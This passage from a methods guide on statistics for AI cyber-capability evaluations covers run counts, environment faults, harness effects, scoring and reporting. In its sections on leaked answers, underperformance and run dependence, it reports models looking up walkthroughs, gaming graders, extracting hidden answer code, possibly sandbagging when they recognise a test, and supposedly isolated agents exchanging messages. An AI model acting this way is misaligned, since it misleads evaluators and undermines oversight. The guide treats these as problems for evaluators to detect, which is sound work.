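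Three runs can't show where the total will level off. The agent may already have found nearly everything it can, or there may be many more vulnerabilities that it would find only once in 50 runs. The beta-binomial model could help if applied to vulnerabilities instead of tasks, but it would have to account for the fact that effort spent on one vulnerability leaves less of the run's budget for the others in the same application.

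### What does a success cost?

At $10 a run and a 2% success rate, each success costs $500 on average, so the ten failed runs in the opening example are consistent with an attack that many criminals could afford. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. If running costs fall by a factor of 100, an attack that used to cost $100,000 costs $1,000.

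When some targets are harder than others, the cost per success depends on which targets the attacker will accept and how many times they try each one. If the agent has a 20% success probability on half the targets and none on the rest, an attacker who will accept any victim can try each target once, paying $100 per success. One who tries each target up to 20 times before giving up pays about $250 per success. An attacker who needs to break into one particular company has a 50% chance of never succeeding, however much they spend.

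Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured costs on 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs of each and a limit of $2.10 per run for these models:

| Model | Success rate | Runs refused | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.14 |

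(The published costs are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in one.)

GPT-5.6 Sol appears cheapest because it refused most runs and refusals cost almost nothing. Its result reflects the safeguards on the account used for testing more than the model's ability, and someone who bypassed them could have very different costs. Reports should therefore give the success rate and the number of refusals next to any cost per success.

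### Conditions that change the rate

**Defended targets.** A defender can end the campaign after a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the defender has probability d of catching and permanently blocking the attacker, an attacker with unlimited tries eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). For p = 2% and d = 10%, that is about 17%, while the same attacker would almost certainly succeed against an undefended target. Defenders may also repair a weakness after the first break-in, which stops later attempts on every target with the same flaw. Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders, but note that these are much harder to build and depend on the defenders' skill.

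**Human help.** In the RAND tests, Claude Code solved every capture-the-flag challenge for less than $20 in total. A person occasionally had to deal with a hung process, but the instructions required no real knowledge of security. In a fully automatic evaluation, such a hang could turn a success into a failure. Help can also matter at the end of a task. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of software tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. The automatic score overstated what the agent could deliver alone, but a skilled user could perhaps have finished some of its work.

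An agent that remembers its failed attempts can become more likely to succeed with each retry. If its chance of success starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, it has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten tries, compared with 18% if it starts afresh each time and stays at 2%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this kind of retry from their model, and Conde and colleagues didn't test it. Evaluators can test it by giving the agent notes from its earlier attempts and counting the whole sequence as one run.

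Deployment tasks can differ from test tasks. Users don't choose targets at random, and an attacker who learns which half of the targets are vulnerable can raise the average success rate from 10% to 20% with the same model. Attackers may also change their requests in response to safeguards, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, which helps only as long as future requests resemble past ones.

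### How informative is a pilot?

A trial in real conditions avoids some of these problems, but a trial with no successes provides little evidence about a deployment of the same size. The table applies the usual 95% bound after zero successes to the next 1,000 attempts, assuming that those attempts are independent and have the same success probability as the trial.

| Pilot attempts, all failed | Highest success probability that fits | Expected successes in the next 1,000 at that rate | Chance of at least one |
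|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 5% |

A pilot needs about 58 times as many runs as the deployment to rule out a greater than 5% chance of at least one success during deployment.

Small pilots are much better at showing whether a test result carries over at all. If an agent succeeded against real companies at the same 30% rate as on a cyber range, it would have only a 3% chance of failing against all ten companies in a pilot. Ten authorised penetration tests could therefore show that the range greatly overstates the agent's ability against defended networks. The tests need to target ten different companies, because repeated attacks on one company all face the same defences.

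Monitored deployment provides far more runs than testing does, but most of them include no attempted attack. Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions and finds no successful attack. If one session in 1,000 was a real attempt, only 1,000 sessions count as evidence. If the monitor would catch only 60% of successes, those 1,000 attempts are equivalent to 600 under perfect monitoring, and the upper bound on the success rate is 0.5%. The developer has to estimate both the share of sessions that are real attempts and the share of successes the monitor catches. The second can be estimated, for example, by planting simulated attacks and counting how many the monitor catches.

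Near misses can give an earlier warning. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This also reduces the mismatch between test and use, because the data come from real requests. For cyber agents, a record of how far each attempted attack got could serve the same purpose. Simulating a deployment is less dangerous than learning from a real one. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* notes that it loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare.

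A developer can also release a model in stages and stop at the first sign of serious misuse. If 0.1% of attempted attacks succeed, a stage with 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of including at least one success. But that evidence comes from a real attack, which may be tolerable if it is a minor break-in but not if it releases a dangerous pathogen.

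## Which errors do repeated runs leave in place?

Repeated runs leave systematic error in place. This error comes from something all the runs share, such as a broken file or a poor prompt, and it pushes the average in one direction. Repetition reduces only random error, which differs from run to run and tends to cancel out in an average.

Suppose an agent would break into a machine in 40% of runs, but a fault in the test network blocks half of the attacks that would have succeeded. The evaluator then measures a success rate of about 20%. The table shows a typical result for each number of runs, and how often the exact 95% interval would contain the true rate of 40%.

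| Runs | Successes | Exact 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3–56% | 89% |
| 100 | 20 | 13–29% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18–23% | Practically zero |

With ten runs, the interval is usually wide enough to include the right answer, but with 1,000 it is narrow enough to make the evaluator confident in a wrong one. The typical total error, √(bias² + variance), falls only from 24 points with ten runs to 20 with 1,000, because the bias, a 20-point systematic error, remains.

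An error can be systematic in one evaluation and random in another. If the server is slow on Monday, it affects every run in an evaluation done entirely that day, but the effect averages out if the evaluator spreads the runs over a month. To find a systematic error, the evaluator has to change something the runs have in common, or read the transcripts to see why the runs ended as they did.

### Faults in the test environment

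In the International Network's joint exercise, Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts of failed InterCode runs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and for signs of missing files or tools. They found possible environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's.

On one task, the agent tried to download a file, but the test machine could not look up the website's address, even though the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed all ten runs. Ten failures would normally put an agent's success probability below 26%, but the test machine probably caused these failures.

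On another task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". This mistake alone caused 4 of 10 runs to fail. A fault like this doesn't stop every run, so it can look like ordinary variation in the scores.

Faults may also have distorted the comparison between the two models. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode runs and Model F in 56.5%, a lead of 11 points. If the evaluator drops the failed runs that show signs of a fault, the rates become about 70% for Model E and 68% for Model F. If all those runs would have succeeded without the fault, Model F would be ahead, 74% to 72%.

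Both corrections probably go too far. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, and a keyword search can mistake an agent's own errors for faults. For example, Model F tried to use a nonexistent tool in a third of its runs. Even so, the results don't support much confidence in an 11-point lead.

The best check is to solve each task by hand or with a scripted solution, in the environment the agent will use, before the evaluation starts. After the evaluation, the evaluator should read transcripts from every task the agent failed on every run.

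Limits on memory and processing power can also lower scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and harness. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

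Most of that gain came from making the tasks easier, not from preventing crashes. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points as agents used the extra resources to install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

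Anthropic recommends running a benchmark at several resource levels and choosing a range in which scores differ by no more than chance would explain. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0, which also fixed 19 tasks. They distinguish changes that require new runs, such as a corrected prompt, from changes that only require new grades, such as a corrected scorer. Scoring errors are therefore much easier to fix than environment faults if evaluators save complete transcripts and final states, because they can regrade the saved runs.

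### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Even if nothing is broken, a different set-up can give a different score. Seah and colleagues tried two alternatives to their standard prompt, one that asked for chain-of-thought reasoning and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example.

| InterCode success rate | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
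| Model E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

If results varied as much under the standard prompt as under the others, each model's largest drop is between two and three times its standard error, so both drops are probably real. An evaluator who had used only the worked-example prompt would have underestimated both models by about five points, and more runs would not have revealed the error. On Cybench, where both models nearly always failed, no prompt changed the average by more than 1.5 points.

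Temperature had a larger effect on Model E. Between the lowest and highest settings, the number of distinct commands it tried more than doubled while its average score fell by 39%. (The exercise's summary names Model F as the sensitive one, which contradicts the detailed results. No number of runs would catch that kind of mistake.)

Removing a tool had only a small effect on success, but it made the agents use far more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and Model F 120 times as many. Under a tight token budget, removing the tool might have caused many of the successful runs to fail.

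The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The same model scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

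Those are the best scores in each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% with the maximum setting in both harnesses, and 17.5% and 98.0% with the low setting.

ARC Prize treats both scores as valid. The standard-harness score compares models under identical conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually needs the second kind of score, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best.

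OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells access to both features, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with its result.

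Weak elicitation can also come from telling the agent too little. When Wiedmann and colleagues varied the configuration of coding agents on four scientific tasks, the information in the prompt mattered more than the time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a strong enough model to use it. Giving an agent a verification tool changed how it checked its work, but asking it to verify its answer hardly did. Cyber tasks may differ, but an attacker who knows something about the target could plausibly help the agent by including that information in the prompt.

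An evaluator can check for weak elicitation by trying several prompts, harnesses and levels of help on a few representative tasks. If the score keeps rising, the original result was only a lower bound. These tasks should be separate from the final test. Otherwise the evaluator may pick a set-up that did well by luck, and the final score will be too high.

### Leaked answers and scoring rules

The errors described so far mostly make agents look less capable, but leaked answers and scoring loopholes make them look more capable. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, distinguishes *solution contamination*, in which a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In CAISI's cyber evaluations, some models looked up published walkthroughs, and some crashed a server with a generic attack instead of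 exploiting the intended weakness.

On Cybench, CAISI found that at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because of leaked answers. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. So few cases barely change an average score, but if an agent has never solved a particular task without a leaked answer, a single leak can produce a success that looks like proof of the capability.

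CAISI had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it had language models review them using a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark. Evaluators can also include tasks that have no legitimate solution, where any success must come from cheating or a scoring error. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

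Closing the loopholes can lower scores noticeably. CVE-Bench measures agents' offensive cyber skills, and its maintainers revised it to block shortcuts and to recognise legitimate attacks that the old scoring missed. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang reports that two of the fixes prevented cheating and reduced agents' success rates.

After finding a cheat, the evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. This choice can matter more than all the random error in the evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

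| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The 5-to-40-hour interval reflects uncertainty under one scoring rule, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which rule to use.

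Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the run assumes the model cheats equally often on the tasks it could and couldn't have solved. In this case, discarding these runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

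A better solution, when the evaluator has the resources, is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. An improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. With the leaks blocked, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have understated what the agents could do.

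### Refusals and underperformance

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In the latest version of Terminal-Bench, refusals account for many of the remaining errors, and the maintainers removed two tasks because of them. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but doing the same in a dangerous-capability evaluation could remove the tasks that matter most.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If an agent never refused, it would succeed in 60% of runs on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones, an average of 40%. But it refuses half the runs on the hard tasks. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 35%. If the evaluator drops refusals and pools the remaining runs, the score is about 47%, because most of those runs are on easy tasks. Dropping refusals and then averaging the success rates of the tasks gives the correct 40%, as long as the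 refused runs would have succeeded as often as the other runs on the same task.

If the agent refuses every run of a task, no scoring rule can show whether it could have done the task, so the evaluator needs a version of the model without the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. Results from the version with safeguards are still useful for estimating what an ordinary user could get the model to do.

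Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. A model that recognises a test might hold back and fail in a way that looks genuine. Kaur points out that more tests may then add little information, because a single decision by the model affects all the results.

Suppose a dangerous agent would succeed in 30% of runs if it tried, but there is a 20% chance that it recognises the test and deliberately fails every run. The probability that it fails n runs is

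0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ

An agent with no ability would fail every run. If the dangerous agent never held back, ten failures would cut the odds that the evaluator is testing it, rather than the incapable agent, by a factor of 35. With a 20% chance that it holds back, ten failures cut those odds by a factor of only 4.5, and no number of failures could cut them by more than a factor of 5. To get past that limit, the evaluator has to make the agent less likely to recognise the test or hold back.

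Evaluators can look for signs of underperformance by comparing test results with ordinary use, or by removing clues that a task is a test and seeing whether the score rises. An agent that fails easy steps but manages harder ones of the same kind may also be underperforming. A little further training on correct solutions may bring out ability the model was not using, though it may also teach the model something new.

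It also helps to read the model's reasoning. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and found that a substantial amount of it was about the evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that the model held back. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's overt misbehaviour, but warned that a cleaner record from a later model could mean it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators seldom have before a release.

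### When runs depend on one another

The usual formula for the standard error requires runs to be independent of one another for a given success probability. If runs share a server, a cache or a source of information, they may tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has less evidence than the same number of independent runs would provide.

The *effective number of runs* is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average. The correction for repeated runs of one task works here too, with ρ as the correlation between any two of the n runs:

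effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of runs n grows, the effective number of independent runs approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.1, no amount of repetition gives more information than ten independent runs.

Shared infrastructure could easily cause a correlation of that size. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure the effect. Suppose good and bad days are equally common, and an agent succeeds in 40% of runs on good days and 10% on bad days. Its overall success rate is 25%. The variance of the daily success rate is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the total variance of a run's outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The correlation between two runs on the same day is therefore 0.0225 / 0.1875 = 0.12.

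| Total runs | Effective number, all on one day | Effective number, spread evenly over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 78 |

Thirty runs spread over ten days give a more precise estimate than 1,000 runs on one day. Anthropic recommends running public coding benchmarks at different times and on several days. (In the last column, n in the formula's denominator is the number of runs per day.)

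An evaluator who does all the runs on one day can't detect this problem from the scores. On a bad day, the runs look like independent attempts by an agent with a 10% success rate. Correlation also makes a string of failures more likely. In this example, an agent would fail all 30 runs on a single day about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the runs were independent. To estimate ρ, the evaluator needs several runs on each of several days.

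A run can also affect later runs by making changes that resetting the virtual machine doesn't undo, such as new pages on the internet. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses commercial websites that automatically create a permanent page for each search query. Agents that search these sites leave traces of their work in public web addresses, which later agents may find. A shared download cache or user account could cause the same problem inside a test network. Evaluators can look for these effects by comparing early runs with late ones, or by repeating some runs in a completely new environment.

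Direct contact between agents is a more serious problem, because one agent can give the others the answer. If one of ten agents finds a hidden string and shares it, the evaluator may record ten successes but has evidence of only one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

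To test isolation, an evaluator can put a unique string in each run's environment and search the other runs' transcripts for it. A match shows that information leaked between runs, but agents may also pass on information without copying the string. The evaluator should also check the network logs for traffic to shared services, and make each run's answer a different hidden string so that an answer copied from another run fails.

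## What do evaluators report, and what do replication standards ask of them?

Readers can judge the random error in a score only if the evaluator reports the number of runs and how much their results varied. Some evaluators run each task once and others ten times, and the error bars on their charts can represent several different quantities.

### Runs and error bars in current practice

| Evaluation | Runs per task | Summary or uncertainty reported |
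|---|---|---|
| AISI, easier capture-the-flag tasks | 10 for older models, 5 from GPT-5 on | Average success rate |
| AISI, harder capture-the-flag tasks | 5 | Average success rate |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 5 to 15 | Average steps, with a band from the worst run to the best |
| AISI, cyber time horizons | Not given | 50% and 95% bootstrap bands |
| METR, time horizons | 6 | 95% bootstrap interval |
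| Seah and colleagues, Cybench and InterCode | 10 | Standard deviation across runs |
| Kassianik and colleagues, Cybench | 3 | Average success rate, no interval |
| *AgentCyberRange* | 3 | Average, and share of targets solved at least once |

On The Last Ones, AISI has 15 runs each for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 each up to 100 million. The bands on its chart show the gap between the best and worst run, which tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap is 3.5 standard deviations with 15 runs and 2.3 with 5, so a model's band would shrink by about a third at 10 million tokens even if its runs varied as much as before. AISI marks this point with a dashed line, but a reader could still mistake the narrower band for greater consistency.

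A band from the worst run to the best has one exact interpretation, as a confidence interval for the median run. The confidence level is at least about 94% for five runs, because the probability that all five fall on the same side of the true median is at most 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For ten runs, the level is at least about 99.8%. However, the line that AISI plots inside the band is the mean, not the median.

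Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at developers' recent benchmark charts and found that the error bars, where there were any, almost always extended one standard error in each direction. With large samples, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time. If two models have equal standard errors and their bars just fail to overlap, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, which is weak evidence that one is better. Arawjo found only one organisation, METR, that used 95% intervals.

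Many of the error bars also lacked a clear label. Anthropic described some of its own as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which, as Arawjo points out, leaves unclear whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem, which captures variation between runs but not between problems. If so, these bars can support only claims about the problems in that benchmark.

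Academic papers have a similar record. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially revised a language-model benchmark at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this figure as the share that ran statistical tests, but it also includes papers that only gave an error bar. In 17.1% of the papers, researchers randomly sampled at least some test items from a defined set of possible tasks. In the rest, even a correctly calculated standard error gives no firm basis for generalizing to similar tasks.

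The 16% is approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers benchmarks in general. On dangerous-capability evaluations specifically, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) reported in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many developers' model reports gave too little information about how the tests were run, what the results were and how they affected the judgement of risk.

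### Which results can outsiders check?

In the usage common in computer science, a result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again with the same set-up. It is *reproducible* if another team gets it with that set-up, and *replicable* if another team reaches the same conclusion with a set-up of its own. (Some fields reserve "reproducible" for results that others can recalculate from the original data.)

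| Property | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | The outcome of every run, from at least two rounds of testing by the original team |
| Reproducibility | The tasks, the harness, the settings and the exact model version |
| Replicability | The model, a clear statement of the claim, and tasks of the outsider's own |

Evaluators have a good reason to keep tasks secret, since a model trained on published tasks may score higher than it would on new ones. If the tasks are secret but the model is available, outsiders can test only replicability. If their result differs from the original, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the tasks, the scaffold or an error by either team.

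If the developer withdraws or replaces the model, outsiders can't rerun the evaluation. They can still recalculate the results if the evaluator published the outcome of each run. AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task, produces 355 pass-or-fail outcomes, which would fit on one page. With them, a reader could separate within-task from between-task variance and calculate an interval for either kind of claim.

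Safeguards can prevent replication just as withdrawing a model can. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, it refused all 117 runs before using any tool. They attribute the resulting 0% score to the policy filter and don't treat it as evidence about the model's ability. A second team with ordinary access can't confirm or refute a developer's claim about such a model.

Shared software removes one obstacle to replication. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. Teams can share a harness without sharing their tasks. But even when two teams use the same benchmark, they can set it up differently. On Cybench, the International Network's joint exercise limited each run by tokens, while Kassianik and colleagues limited it by cost, used one task fewer and allowed up to three submitted answers. A gap between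 two published Cybench scores may come from these choices.

Two changes in AISI's published figures show how much repetition by a single team can matter. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later posted a figure of 3 of 10, without explaining whether it had run the model again or rescored a run. If it did a new set of ten runs, the change is unremarkable, because two sets of ten runs by an agent with a 25% success rate give different counts 79% of the time.

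The other change reversed a ranking. AISI first reported a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a later AISI figure of 68.6%, which moves Mythos Preview from just ahead of GPT-5.5, at 71.4%, to just behind it. All the later percentages are consistent with 105 runs, which would be 21 tasks with five runs each. If the within-task variance is 0.10, two repetitions of a test that size would differ by 3.5 points on average. Chance alone could therefore explain the drop, though a change in the tasks or the checkpoint may have contributed.

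Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on these kinds of tasks. The Decoder described the result better, noting that the gap was within the margin of error.

### What happened when second teams tried?

Exact reproductions of a dangerous-capability evaluation seem to be rare. The closest example is the cyber part of the International Network's joint exercise, where the teams started from matching set-ups. The other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, involved more countries but less repetition. Seah and colleagues report that Singapore ran the tests and the other participants annotated the transcripts, while France and South Korea also tried their own variations. This design checks whether people in different countries grade the same behaviour alike, but a fault in Singapore's set-up would affect everyone's results.

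There is more evidence on replicability, because several teams have tested the same models on different tasks. GPT-5.5 and a recent Claude Opus model appear in three sets of published cyber results.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks, from The Decoder | 71.4% | 48.6% (version 4.7) | 22.8 points |
| Cybench, from Kassianik and colleagues | 94.1% | 76.2% (version 4.8) | 17.9 points |
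| *AgentCyberRange*, networks | 31.7% | 15.0% (version 4.7) | 16.7 points |
| *AgentCyberRange*, web applications | 16.1% | 14.5% (version 4.7) | 1.6 points |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on all four sets of tasks, with a large lead on three. Because the teams did not share tasks or harnesses, this is much better evidence than any one team's result that it is the stronger attacker. But its success rate ranged from 16% to 94% across the four sets, so a safety threshold that a developer defines as a success rate on one suite has no clear meaning on another.

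Trends can also be replicated. In February, AISI estimated from its own suite that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Using METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a similar period. The tasks and testers were different, so faults in one suite can't explain both trends. But both estimates rely on many of the same developers' models and on human completion times that are partly guesses, so they could share an error from those sources.

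An explicit standard for how closely results must agree would make such comparisons more useful. If two teams each run an agent ten times on a task it completes 30% of the time, their success rates will differ by at least 30 percentage points in 22% of cases, even if neither team makes a mistake. Without a standard, they may look for a fault that doesn't exist or dismiss a real difference as noise. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference is only 6.5 points, so a 30-point gap would almost certainly have a cause other than chance.

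### Reporting the best of several runs

A report can mislead even when every result in it is correct, if the evaluator chose which runs to include. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks and succeeds in half of all runs, with the within-task and between-task variances used earlier (0.10 and 0.15). If the evaluator runs the whole suite five times, "best of five" could mean either the highest of the five suite scores or the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

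| Passes through the suite | Average score | Best single pass | Best attempt at each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% | 77% |

The last column of the table assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution. All 12 scores in the table describe the same agent. If one developer reports an average and another reports the best of five attempts at each task, a 20-point gap between their models may be due only to the difference in scoring.

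Choosing the best result has a larger effect on a single range, because the scores vary more. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent with a 30% success rate ten times, repeats the ten runs twice after small prompt changes that don't affect the success rate, and reports the best of the three sets. The reported rate averages 42%, and it is at least 50% in 39% of cases.

Selective reporting can also hide a capability. If an agent succeeds in 10% of runs and a developer does three ten-run evaluations, there is a 72% chance that at least one has no successes. The developer could make the agent look safe by reporting only that evaluation and describing the others as trial runs. If the developer has to report all 30 runs together, the chance of reporting no successes is 4%.

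The best run still helps show whether the agent can do something at all. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most informative pair of results, since one dangerous output may matter even if the average is harmless. In a made-up example in their standard, a model scores 52.6% as a mean of five runs and 63.7% as a best of five. The second score also used a larger resource limit, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from selection. If the standard deviation between runs were 8.2 points, as elsewhere in the example, choosing the best of five runs would by itself add about 9.5 points.

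### Deciding in advance

Preregistration makes selection harder to hide, because researchers record their plan before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report of the results before work on the tested model begins. McCaslin and colleagues cite several models, including the reporting checklists and preregistration that medicine and the social sciences adopted after similar problems, and the reproducibility checklists that machine-learning researchers already use.

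For a cyber evaluation, the plan would have to cover the decisions that can change the result: the tasks, the number of runs, the token budget, the main summary statistic, and how to score refusals, faulty runs and cheating. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating is scored. An evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after seeing all three estimates can in effect choose the result.

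The plan also needs a stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator keeps running an agent until it succeeds once, and then reports one success in however many runs it took. If the true success rate is p, the reported rate averages

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If an evaluator stops at the first success and divides one by the number of runs, the estimated success rate for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will average 26%. The estimate is too high because a lucky early success ends the evaluation before more failures can lower the rate. Stopping at the first success is a reasonable way to find out whether the agent can do the task, but the number of runs is then a poor basis for estimating how often it succeeds. Readers can correct for the stopping rule only if they know it, and they can't infer it from "1 of 4" alone.

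A developer can also preregister what would prove its conclusion wrong. Under STREAM, the reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues, a report should give these falsification conditions and state whether the developer registered them in advance. For instance, a developer could commit to abandoning its claim that the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time if it sees two successes in 46 runs. Without such a condition, a developer can dismiss an unexpected success as a fluke or decide afterwards that the task was not very dangerous.

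Elicitation is hard to plan fully because evaluators have to try different prompts and tools to see what works. The International Network advises evaluators to do this on tasks kept separate from the final test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus two to five tasks for initial exploration. It calls mixing the tuning and test tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

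Cyber suites have few tasks, so setting some aside for tuning can make the final result much less precise. If an evaluator keeps 10 of 40 tasks for the final test and runs each five times, the standard error for a claim about similar tasks is 13 points, compared with 6.5 points if all 40 were used. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. An evaluator with 40 tasks could reasonably tune on 10 and test on 30, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points.

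Plans sometimes have to change, for example when an agent finds an unexpected route or a server fails. The evaluator can then report both the planned analysis and the new one, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial with novices. Secrecy isn't a strong objection to preregistration, because a developer can lodge the plan with a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.

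### What the official texts require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the conditions tested, and externally valid if it holds in real conditions.

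All three properties affect how many runs an evaluation needs, though none of them specifies a number. A developer can hardly demonstrate reproducibility with ten runs if two teams that made no mistakes would often get very different counts. A regulator would have to say how close two results must be, and how often, before anyone could check whether an evaluation met the requirement.

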